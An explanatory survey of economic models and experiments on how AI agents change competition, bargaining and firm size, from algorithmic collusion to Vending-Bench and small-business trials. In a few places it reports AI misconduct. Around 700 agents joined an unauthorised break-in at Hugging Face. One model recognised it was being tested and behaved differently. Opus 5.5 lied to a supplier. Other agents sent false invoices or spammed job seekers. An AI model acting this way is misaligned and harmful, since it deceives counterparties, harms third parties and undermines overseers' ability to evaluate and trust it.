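At the start, both agents forecast a profit of 837 from the low output, 778 from the middle output of 30 units and 534 from the high output, so both choose the low output. The price comes out at 55, apart from random noise, and profits are higher than forecast, so they choose it again. Either firm could raise its profit from 1,013 to 1,125 by producing 30 units, at least until the other responded. But the forecast for 30 units stays at 778 because neither agent ever tests it. Customers pay 55 instead of the 40 they would pay under ordinary competition. The usual theory of collusion attributes high prices to each firm's fear of retaliation, but here they persist because neither agent learns that it could earn more by raising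 output.

But the high price depends on where the agents start. If both agents' initial forecast for the middle output is 900 instead of 778 and nothing else changes, both begin by producing 30 units, learn that this earns slightly less than 900, and never try the low output, which they still expect to earn 837. The market gets stuck at a price of 40 just as firmly as it did at the high price. The theorem establishes that agents of this kind stop exploring, but not that they stop at a profitable output.

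The agents in the example are also quite simple. Each keeps a separate record of prices for each output level, so it learns nothing about producing 30 units from a thousand observations at 22.5. An agent that understood the demand curve could use a price of 55 to work out its rival's output, and then calculate the 1,125 it would earn by producing 30. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to the journal issue in which the model appeared, treats working out what an untried action would do as a higher level of strategic reasoning than estimating the effect of a familiar one. As AI gets better at the higher level, a whole market should be less likely to get stuck on a mistake that a calculation could reveal. The general theorem allows more sophisticated theories than the example does, but a forecast about an untried action can still be wrong, and a really new business model offers little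 to calculate from.

This kind of lock-in would be hard to spot. A firm whose fixed business model is "research the market and launch new products" would keep launching them and look active from outside, even though the range of business models had stopped growing.

### Why managers might leave it alone

A person could break the deadlock by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue. Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can sense when their picture of a market is incomplete and that current AI cannot. Their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Even if they are right, the manager must still want to add a new model.

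In the model, a manager can pay to search for a more efficient way of working. If the search succeeds, the market is thrown into disorder for a while as every agent relearns. Afterwards it may return to comfortable high prices, in which case the firm keeps its savings, or turn to hard competition, in which case it doesn't. The manager should search only if

q × D × (2w − 1) × S > C + q × (1 − D) × V

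where *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, *w* is the chance that the comfortable times return, *S* is the present value of the savings, *C* is the cost of the search and of any retaliation, and *V* is the present value of carrying on as before. *D* is what a dollar received after the disorder is worth today.

Suppose the search has a 50% chance of success and costs $10 million in all, the savings are worth $100 million, the comfortable times return with a probability of 80%, and a dollar after the disorder is worth 81 cents now. The left side is then $24.3 million. A firm whose current business is worth $100 million searches, because the right side is only $19.5 million. If the business is worth $300 million, the right side rises to $38.5 million and the firm does not search. A firm has more to lose by disturbing its AI when the AI has done well for it.

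The formula assumes that the firm earns nothing during the disorder, which overstates the cost. But it understates the cost of a turn to hard competition, which it sets equal to what the innovation would have saved, although the paper describes profits in that case as approaching zero. The general point holds despite both problems. The model also implies that firms with cheap capital are more willing to search, because they can wait longer for the benefits. Large, safe incumbents usually have the cheapest capital, so if a firm inside the industry breaks the deadlock, it may well be one that is already big.

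### Advice that people follow

In Neshenko and Ryall's model, firms carry out whatever the agent recommends. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) focuses on people who ignore recommendations, as some do in real companies. The paper builds on the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". A strategist, human or AI, announces one or two decisions so that everyone else can make choices that fit them.

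Letting an AI make a firm's strategy creates value in two ways. Gans calls the first the decision quality effect. Suppose the right store format is worth $10 million to a retailer, and its manager would pick that format 60% of the time, while an AI would pick it 90% of the time. Letting the AI choose is worth an extra $3 million on average. The second is the coordination effect. Suppose also that a format that suits the company's locations is worth $8 million, whether or not it would be the best format on its own. A manager who overlooks this and chooses alone can expect $6 million, so a strategist who fits the format to the locations gains the company $2 million, even if the strategist knows less about store formats than the manager does.

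An AI strategist without formal authority can only advise, so its value depends on how often people follow its advice. In Gans's example, managers follow it 85% of the time on supply chains, where the AI has plenty of data to support its advice, but 40% of the time on entering a new market. If coordinating decisions is worth $10 million in each case, formal authority adds $1.5 million in supply chains, because it changes only the 15% of cases in which managers would have refused, and $6 million in market entry. Authority therefore adds less in the case where the AI's analysis is better. Low trust alone doesn't justify giving the AI authority, though, because people may distrust it for good reason. When the AI has very little data, its judgement is poor and the power to enforce it is worth little. Gans finds that authority is usually worth most between these extremes, when the AI's judgement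 is already good but people don't yet trust it.

This analysis assumes that AI is strong with data and weak at judgement. Gans calls this picture a caricature and traces it to an episode of *Star Trek*. Stronger AI may greatly shift the boundary between its strengths and weaknesses, but the link between credibility and authority would still hold on either side.

For competing firms, this implies that trust in the AI is a complementary asset. Two retailers can rent the same AI and get the same advice, but if one follows it 85% of the time and the other 40%, their results will be very different, and neither can buy the other's working habits. Gans also suggests that an AI-led firm might be good at committing itself to expansion, since rivals would expect it to stick to its rules, while a human-led firm would move into new kinds of product. Markets with both types could then see more investment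 and lower profits. This suggestion about mixed markets is informal reasoning and doesn't come from the model, which has only one firm.

### How copying changes the size of firms

An AI strategist can explain a plan to every regional manager at once, which no chief executive can do. If AI makes coordination that much easier, it may change how large a firm can usefully become. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models this effect. It separates competence (how well a worker or an AI does a task) from coordination (how well they work with others).

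Adding people to a firm lets them divide up the work, but each person then has more colleagues to keep up with. In the paper's main example these forces balance at

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where *c* is the average coordination ability in the firm. Competence does not appear. Making every worker twice as good at every task doubles the firm's output and leaves its best size where it was.

| Coordination, *c* | Best size (people or AI copies) |
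|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

When *c* is above 1, a bigger firm is always more productive per worker. With *c* at 1.1, an AI-only firm that is already large can produce ten times as much for about eight times the cost. This is a natural monopoly, as in gas and electricity, but caused by coordination rather than by pipes and cables. Imas and colleagues prove that as a market grows, each firm's share shrinks towards zero if AI's coordination is below the threshold, whereas almost all production moves into firms as large as the market if it is above. Before AI reaches the threshold, firms may get smaller because a manager with good agents needs fewer people, so a falling average firm size over the next few years would not rule out a sudden jump later.

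Copying can also lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. Skilled people earn what economists call a "rent", or income above what it would take to keep them working, because they are scarce, whereas anyone can run another copy of an AI for the cost of the computing. The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. When an AI that matches the average human becomes available, the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. All fourteen keep their jobs because coders and writers cover each other's weaknesses, so a mixed team outperforms a group of identical AI copies that are average at everything. Firms built on unusual combinations of people can therefore survive even when AI outperforms most of their members.

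The paper stresses that these are not forecasts, and it expects regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity to prevent any "firm singularity". It also describes current AI as fairly poor at coordinating. Its evidence includes a 2025 finding that teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of benchmark tasks, and the July 2026 incident in which about 700 supposedly isolated agents joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper treats the incident as a failure of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned work. But hundreds of agents organised themselves without anyone's help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the threshold is far away.

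### Where the models disagree

Several of these models separate concentration from profit, and they do so in opposite directions.

| Model | Assumption that matters most | Concentration | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen | Using AI takes more assets than older methods do | Gaps widen but do not snowball | Rise most for asset-rich firms |
| Vincent and colleagues | Combining capital always pays | Rises without limit | Go to whoever has the capital |
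| Neshenko and Ryall | Agents learn only from what they try | Not determined | Can stay high for every incumbent |
| Gans | Results depend on whether people follow the AI | Not modelled | Higher where staff and AI agree |
| Imas and colleagues | AI coordination may pass a threshold | One giant firm in a large market, above the threshold | Zero |

The giant firm in *Organizing Intelligence* breaks even (the zero in the last row) because the model lets an outsider propose to replace the entire industry whenever that would leave customers and workers no worse off. The market is totally concentrated but perfectly contestable. Neshenko and Ryall's two firms can keep their price at 55 because their model contains only incumbents. Under the opposite assumptions about entry, the giant would raise its prices and a newcomer could undercut the two firms. Neshenko and Ryall expect entrants to be the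 most likely source of new business models, since incumbents' agents would have no experience with such models.

Evidence could settle the difference between Vincent and colleagues' capital singularity and Imas and colleagues' giant firm. If companies made up mostly of AI agents become less efficient per agent as they grow, then combining capital has a limit. If they become more efficient with no obvious ceiling, the claim that every combination pays becomes much more plausible. Researchers could also test the disagreement over open-weight models by checking whether small firms that adopt them close the profit gap with large firms or fall further behind.

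Both economic models in which AI agents run whole firms assume that every firm has access to equally powerful AI. This excludes the simplest route to winner-take-all, in which one firm plans better than the rest because it has better AI. The contest formula covers that case. If an AI supplier reserved its best model for one bank, and that made the bank 10% better than its rivals, the bank could gain anything from a negligible advantage to near-total control, depending on how readily customers move to the best offer.

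## Tests in which AI agents run businesses and bargain for people

Researchers can measure what a better AI model is worth to its user by giving some people a stronger agent and others a weaker one, then comparing the deals each group gets. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this with its own staff in December 2025.

### A market for second-hand goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the San Francisco office volunteered to let Claude trade their belongings, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised goods, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

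Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later swapped the goods. The participants didn't know which market was real or that the models differed.

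Because the same people offered the same goods in every market, Anthropic could compare how each person did with each model.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
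| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and only the first three results meet that threshold. The effect on the number of deals is probably the largest. Participants averaged about 5.4 deals each in the real market, counting each deal for both people involved, so two more would be an increase of over a third.

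The mean price was $20.05, so Opus got sellers about 13% more and saved buyers about 12%. The estimates imply that an item would sell for $5.13 more, a quarter of the mean price, if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. The p-values imply wide plausible ranges of 1% to 25% for the seller's advantage and 2% to 22% for the buyer's. Anthropic also warns that the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was partly better at finding good opportunities.

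A 12% better price can raise profit by much more than 12%. A shop that buys its stock for $80, sells it for $100 and has $15 of other costs makes $5. If its agent bought the stock for 12% less, it would make $14.60. But tests with second-hand goods probably overstate what an agent can gain. Bargaining only divides the gap between the least a seller would accept and the most a buyer would pay, and for a broken folding bike that gap is wide. Haiku sold one for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The gap is much narrower for a wholesaler of tinned tomatoes, whose customers know what every competitor charges.

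### Losing without noticing

People with the weaker model didn't seem to mind. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.345). With so few people, the comparison would probably have missed a moderate preference. Even so, the survey had shown participants the results of all four markets, while outside an experiment they would see only one.

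A large retailer could get around this problem by trying two models on thousands of purchases and comparing the prices each one gets. A household or a small haulier makes too few purchases to learn much that way. Big firms may therefore find out sooner which agents are worth paying for, even if everyone can rent the same ones.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item (p = 0.43) or the price that buyers paid (p = 0.778). Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also initially asked for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference fell to about $1 and was not significant (p = 0.275). This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions while Anthropic assigned the models at random. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee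 and Misra, in which people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

The setting was also unusually friendly. Everyone worked for the same company, half the goods sold for $12 or less, and at least one volunteer asked the agent not to haggle because the buyers would be colleagues. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that Opus gets better deals. It also published the results that showed no difference.

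### When the stronger model does worse

An earlier simulation with higher prices found the same pattern. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over 50 products, including cars, electronics and houses. Most models earned nearly ten times as much profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest seller, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much. The multiples are this large because GPT-3.5 closed many deals at very thin margins. A seller that makes $10 on a $1,000 laptop would make ten times as much by raising the price 9%. Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, and the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

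In Zhu and colleagues' test, the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, whereas changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. In Project Deal, the two effects were almost equal. One possible reason for the difference is that only the sellers in Zhu's test knew the wholesale cost. Real shops also know their wholesale costs, so a better agent may be worth more to a shop than to its customers.

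Other tests show that a more capable model does not always get a better deal. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned an average of $2,059 as a buyer. The older and much smaller GPT-4o-mini earned $2,782, even after allowing for the 15.4% of its talks that collapsed and the 11.8% of its deals in which one side accepted a loss. The stronger model tended towards balanced deals. This may reflect how developers train their models more than how well the models can bargain, but a company buying parts would still earn less by using the stronger one.

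In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models haggled over the price of a house, sometimes with one side in a much weaker position, such as a buyer with young children, a cramped apartment and no other house in view. GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, often captured the entire gain as a seller. GPT-4o-mini kept settling at about $225,000 whichever side was weaker. This looks like a gap in strategic capability, because a good negotiator would have used the other side's weakness.

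*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results, although larger models did better within Google's Gemini series. Most models also closed more deals with models from their own series, and GPT-4o did so in four of five markets. If current agents did the same, the supply of AI would have a direct network effect, which it has mostly lacked, because a business would have a reason to rent its agent from the developer its customers and suppliers already use. GPT-4o is more than two years old, though, so researchers would need to repeat the test on newer models before drawing that conclusion.

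### Competing for work

A bargaining test usually ends when two agents agree on a price. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance market in which each deal affects the next. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's income to train. It can see everyone's reputation and who won earlier jobs, but not what rivals bid or how skilled they really are. Apart from some random variation, the market ranks bids by

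score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

where the budget is what the client has offered to pay. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid 35% less than one with a reputation of 0.8 to get the same score. Good work raises an agent's reputation, and a better reputation wins more jobs at higher prices, so early success can help later.

Eight language models competed in this market against two agents that followed fixed rules.

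| Agent | Market share (%) | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0 | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2 | $703 |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0 | $649 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7 | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | $494 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9 | $458 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6 | $443 |
| Fixed rule: specialise | 7.1 | $375 |
| Fixed rule: pursue the biggest budgets | 5.2 | $284 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7 | $212 |

The top agent earned 3.4 times as much as the bottom one, but the market was far from winner-take-all. The agents' shares give a concentration index of about 1,150, compared with 1,000 for ten equal firms. Concentration was low in large part because the rules limited each agent to three of the 16 jobs offered each round, so no agent could have won more than 19% of them.

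GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, finished slightly ahead of GPT-5, which is from the same developer. It did so by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

In a separate test of concentration, Chiu and colleagues used 100 agents that acted at random. They measured inequality in the agents' rewards with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same and close to 1 when one gets nearly everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of job, which fits Hovenkamp's argument that differentiated markets leave room for several firms. Concentration also rose when agents could do more jobs at once. An AI agent with the best reputation can take every job it is competitive for, whereas even the most reputable plumber can fix only one boiler at a time. Since the agents in this test chose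 at random, planning ability cannot explain these results.

### Which strategic abilities pay

The same paper scores agents on three abilities. Metacognition here means that an agent accurately judges how competitive it is, for example by noticing that it keeps losing bids despite a good reputation. Competitive awareness means working out from past results what rivals are doing and which niches they have left open. Strategic planning means sticking to a sensible policy over many rounds, such as training now to win better jobs later.

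A language model graded how much of each ability appeared in the agents' written reasoning, and its grades matched those of human annotators fairly well. Higher grades correlated with higher income, at 0.74 for metacognition, 0.64 for competitive awareness and 0.70 for planning. To test whether the abilities caused the higher income, Chiu and colleagues gave some GPT-5 agents a prompt that made them work through all three questions before acting. Those agents averaged 14.3% of the market, while GPT-5 agents with two standard prompting methods averaged 9.7% and 9.3%. In a further test that added and removed parts of the prompt, each ability raised market share by 3 to 5 percentage points.

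The prompt also changed how agents responded when budgets collapsed. Agents with the prompt then trained in 25% of rounds, up from 9% in normal times, and bid aggressively again when budgets recovered.

All of these agents used the same model, so differences in general ability can't explain the gap. Instructions made little difference in Project Deal, but "bargain hard" covers only how an agent behaves, whereas this prompt specifies what to work out first. A firm could gain a lot from such a prompt, but probably not for long, because rivals can easily write a similar one.

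### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests planning over a longer period. An agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and tries to end the year with as much money as possible. It looks for suppliers online, emails them to haggle and place orders, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leaderboard averages five runs per model.

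Agents used to find even the simpler, original test difficult. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

Scores on the new version roughly doubled during 2026. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017, the best result among three leading models early in the year. GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515 by September. In November Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

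That is still about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate reported by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No person achieved that score in a test, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. On Andon Labs' trend line, the best score rises by $822 a month, which would close the gap in almost five years. If scores kept doubling as they did in 2026, it would close in less than two years.

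The best agents work steadily all year and get good prices from suppliers, either by haggling persistently or by finding cheaper suppliers. But the top model's running costs can offset much of its extra income. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of running GPT-6 Astra for the year at $810, against $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol ended with $14,428. Astra made $1,087 more, but only $381 more after running costs. For a business the size of one vending machine, the two are almost equally good. A chain with a thousand machines might gain much more from Astra if one agent's decisions could serve all of them, since it would spread the $810 over far more sales.

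Newer models didn't always do better. Opus 5.5 made $9,235 and its predecessor Opus 5 made $11,182, although the difference is smaller than the $2,094 margin of error on Opus 5's score. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came twelfth with $9,628. It identified the test and reproduced details of the published paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it treated this as a possible trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks that caution explains only part of the poor result. Still, a model that identifies a test may behave differently in a real shop, so the ranking could change.

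Some of the income also came from lying. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that a competitor already charged it certain prices, when the competitor had refused its request for them. The new supplier matched those prices. A real wholesaler might check the claim, or stop dealing with the agent after discovering the lie, so lying would probably earn less outside a simulation. It also isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and still beat both Sol and Opus 5.5.

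The agent in this test has no competitors at its location, so its scores don't show how well it would run a business when rivals are trying to take its customers. Vending-Bench Arena adds rival machines.

### Real customers

Agents do much worse with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents chose their own products, built websites and bought advertising. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the businesses made 12 sales worth $826 in total, and all of them lost money.

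| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The ranking is a poor guide to business ability. The model that came first sold nothing and won because it spent the least, and an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have beaten all three. Fable made nearly all the sales, including permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, despite its weak result with the vending machine. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its adverts into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. That comparison is more useful than the losses, because many new businesses lose money in their first three days. The losses also exclude the cost of running the models.

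Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher version of the same experiment. Seven leading models each got $300, a computer, 72 hours and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and most of them spent more than half the time in sleep mode. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. The agents used around $2,800 of computing and spent another $360 on purchases.

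In late 2026, an agent that bargains well for someone who already has something to sell may be unable to find customers by itself. For now, this favours firms that already have customers, products and staff to supervise the agent.

### Whether an edge would grow

A small bargaining advantage could grow large if firms reinvest their gains. In a hypothetical example, two traders each start with $1,000, spend all their money on stock every month and sell it at the same prices. One has a better agent and pays 12% less per unit, so the same money buys about 14% more stock. After three months, that trader has roughly 1.5 times as much money as the other, and after a year 4.6 times as much.

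Those numbers depend on two generous assumptions. One is that the market can absorb ever more stock at the same price, which a single vending machine or a small town can't do. The other is that the weaker trader never gets a better agent. If that trader rents the same model after three months, both grow at the same rate from then on and the ratio stays at 1.5. Leading models have been losing their place within months, so the weaker trader could realistically get an equally good agent, unless a supplier restricts access or the trader doesn't notice that their agent is worse, as Project Deal suggests many people wouldn't.

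None of these experiments tests such a feedback loop between competing firms. Project Deal lasted a week, and nobody could use the gains to buy a better agent. A Vending-Bench agent reinvests its profits in inventory for a year, but has no rivals in the solo version. The experiment by Chiu and colleagues comes closest, because reputation and skill carry over from round to round, but agents cannot spend their income and the limit on jobs stops a leader from growing. A better experiment would run for several simulated years and let competing agents all spend their profits on stronger models or more data.

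## Experiments in which people get AI help with business decisions

A trader who is losing to a rival with better AI can rent the same model, but this closes the gap only if both of them do equally well with it. Cheap access is enough to spread the gains if weak businesses gain more from AI than strong ones, but equal access could increase the strong businesses' lead if they gain more.

Experiments on single tasks mostly suggest that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people on a task, although a skill gap remained when they worked without it. Weaker workers may also be keener to use AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, reports a usage rate of 39.3%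 among the lowest-rated customer-service staff and 18.3% among the highest-rated. Results are more mixed in experiments where people decide what a business should do.

### Business plans and the people who judge them

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, ran an early test using applications to a European startup accelerator, which gave each successful applicant €30,000 and practical help. They randomly chose five business plans that the accelerator had accepted and five that it had rejected. GPT-3.5 wrote a new version of each plan from the entrepreneur's description of the problem. An AI also corrected the spelling and grammar in the human plans so that those mistakes wouldn't affect the scores. Then 250 people with investing experience scored all ten businesses, seeing either the human or the AI version of each plan without knowing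 which it was.

The AI plans scored slightly higher than the human plans, by 0.14 standard deviations, and evaluators recommended accepting about 62% of them, compared with 57% of the human plans. The whole advantage in scores came from the rejected applications, where the AI versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the originals. They did no better than the accepted plans. This cut the gap between accepted and rejected businesses from 0.55 to 0.26 standard deviations. Part of the remaining gap may reflect the entrepreneurs' choice of problem, which the AI versions kept.

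The levelling is only in the plans, which nobody had to carry out. The 2,500 scores also cover just ten businesses, and the results for another ten might have differed.

In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a startup competition, using the same criteria as the judges, who were venture capitalists and angel investors. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each plan had about four judges, and agreement between individual judges was only 0.25. At that level of agreement, one investor's scores would have a correlation of about 0.38 with the average of a panel of four, and the average of a second panel of four would have a correlation of about 0.57 with it. The AI therefore agreed with the panel more than a typical single investor would, and nearly as much as a second panel would.

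The AI agreed with the judges most on financials (0.57) and least on innovation (0.21), which is a weakness if success depends on doing something new. Another limitation is that the study compared the AI's scores with the opinions of investors, who often back businesses that fail. Still, Csaszar and colleagues suggest that good appraisal and advice, which used to come from a few very busy people, may no longer be scarce. If so, businesses should differ more in how they use the advice.

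### Two months of advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafes. Most made between about $15 and $340 a month in profit. Half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a business training guide as a placebo, because earlier research had found that such guides almost never change results. Only one participant later mentioned the guide. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit four times over two months.

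On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had also planned in advance to compare owners who started in the top half for performance with those in the bottom half. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%".

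The 2024 working paper provides better evidence that the AI widened the gap between the two groups than that it helped the stronger group. The plausible range for the AI's effect on the stronger group ran from a slight loss to a large gain, while the range for the weaker group lay entirely below zero. The difference between the groups was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). If both estimates are right, a business that made $200 a month would make $230 with the AI and one that made $100 would make $90, which raises the ratio between them from 2 to about 2.6.

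### Good and bad advice on the same list

Owners of strong and weak businesses asked similar questions and got similar answers. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak, and it did no better than chance. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, and the two groups seem to have acted on different ones.

When they described recent changes to their business, 39% of weaker owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with the AI. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

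A discount can help some shops and badly hurt others, depending on their margins. Suppose a shop buys sodas for 40 shillings and sells them for 50. A 10% discount halves its margin from 10 shillings to 5, so it must sell twice as many sodas to make the same profit. A shop that buys them for 20 and also sells them for 50 needs to sell only 20% more. The assistant's only information about a business was what its owner typed, so the owner often had to work out whether a discount suited the shop.

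In a later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers conclude that AI amplifies human judgment when problems are broad and vague. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the split between stronger and weaker owners. The researchers did not randomize which suggestions owners followed, and this part of the analysis was exploratory and relied heavily on the words owners used in surveys. Stronger owners may also have had more cash to try things, in which case complementary assets would explain some of the difference. A follow-up trial could give some weak owners money and others a list of suggestions that an experienced adviser had already screened.

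The result also complicates Gans's argument that an AI strategist is worth more when people follow its advice. Weak owners in Kenya acted on the AI's suggestions, and they would probably have done better to ignore some of them. Newer AI may reduce this problem, because an agent that can read a shop's accounts could do the soda calculation before recommending a discount, and the owner's weak judgment would then do less harm. But the trial ran in 2023, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap a late-2026 agent would close.

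### Showing startups where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a larger effect on revenue in a trial with 515 startups in an accelerator run by the business school INSEAD. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the startups got leading AI models, credits to use them and technical training. The treatment group also studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the control group attended ordinary workshops on entrepreneurship. The trial therefore measures the value of knowing where to use AI when everyone already has it.

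| Outcome | Effect of the case studies |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | +44% |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | +18% |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | −39.5% |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue figure calls for some caution. *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the paper, reports that only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the start of the ten-week experiment. One startup went from nothing to $40,000 during the experiment, and a few like it can raise the average substantially.

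The same summary reports that the capital sought fell by $220,000 per startup, which implies a drop from roughly $560,000 to $340,000. If new firms need that much less money, markets become more contestable, because a large incumbent's cheap capital is less of an advantage. But these are the sums founders said they wanted to raise, and a startup that grows quickly may later find it needs more.

The gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above. This doesn't show that the startups that were strongest at the start gained most, because the comparison is between the best final results in each group. Suppose ten identical startups each earn $10,000, and five of them receive the case studies. In each group of five, four startups stay at $10,000. The fifth reaches $20,000 in the group without the case studies and $80,000 in the group with them. Average revenue is then twice as high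 in the group with the case studies, and all of the gain is at the top, even though no startup began with an advantage.

The startup trial seems to have worked more like this example than like the Kenyan experiment. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post on the full paper, reports that startups with more initial customers or revenue did not gain more, and neither did those with technical founders. AI could therefore make results more unequal without protecting whoever is already ahead. In Kenya, earlier success did predict who gained, which is more worrying for anyone concerned about entrenched leaders. But the two samples are very different. An accelerator for ambitious startups has few members like the struggling Kenyan businesses, and both groups in the startup trial received far more training than the Kenyan owners, who were introduced to their assistant in a five-minute survey.

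### Why levelling tasks may not level firms

In a typical task experiment, the researcher chooses the task and counts better work as success. A business owner has to choose what to work on, and better work at one stage may be worth little if another stage limits the business. For example, if AI makes two hauliers equally good at winning orders but their fleets stay the same size, a haulier whose trucks are already full would gain less than one with trucks to spare.

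| | Orders won per week, before and after AI | Most the vans can deliver | Deliveries before | Deliveries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small haulier | 20, then 60 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| Large haulier | 40, then 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

AI triples the small haulier's orders, helping it more than the large haulier and closing the gap in sales skill between them. But only the large haulier has spare vans, so its deliveries rise from 2 to 2.7 times the small one's. If the large haulier had been the one short of vans, the same AI would have narrowed the gap in deliveries. An experiment that measured only the sales task would show the skill gap closing completely in both cases.

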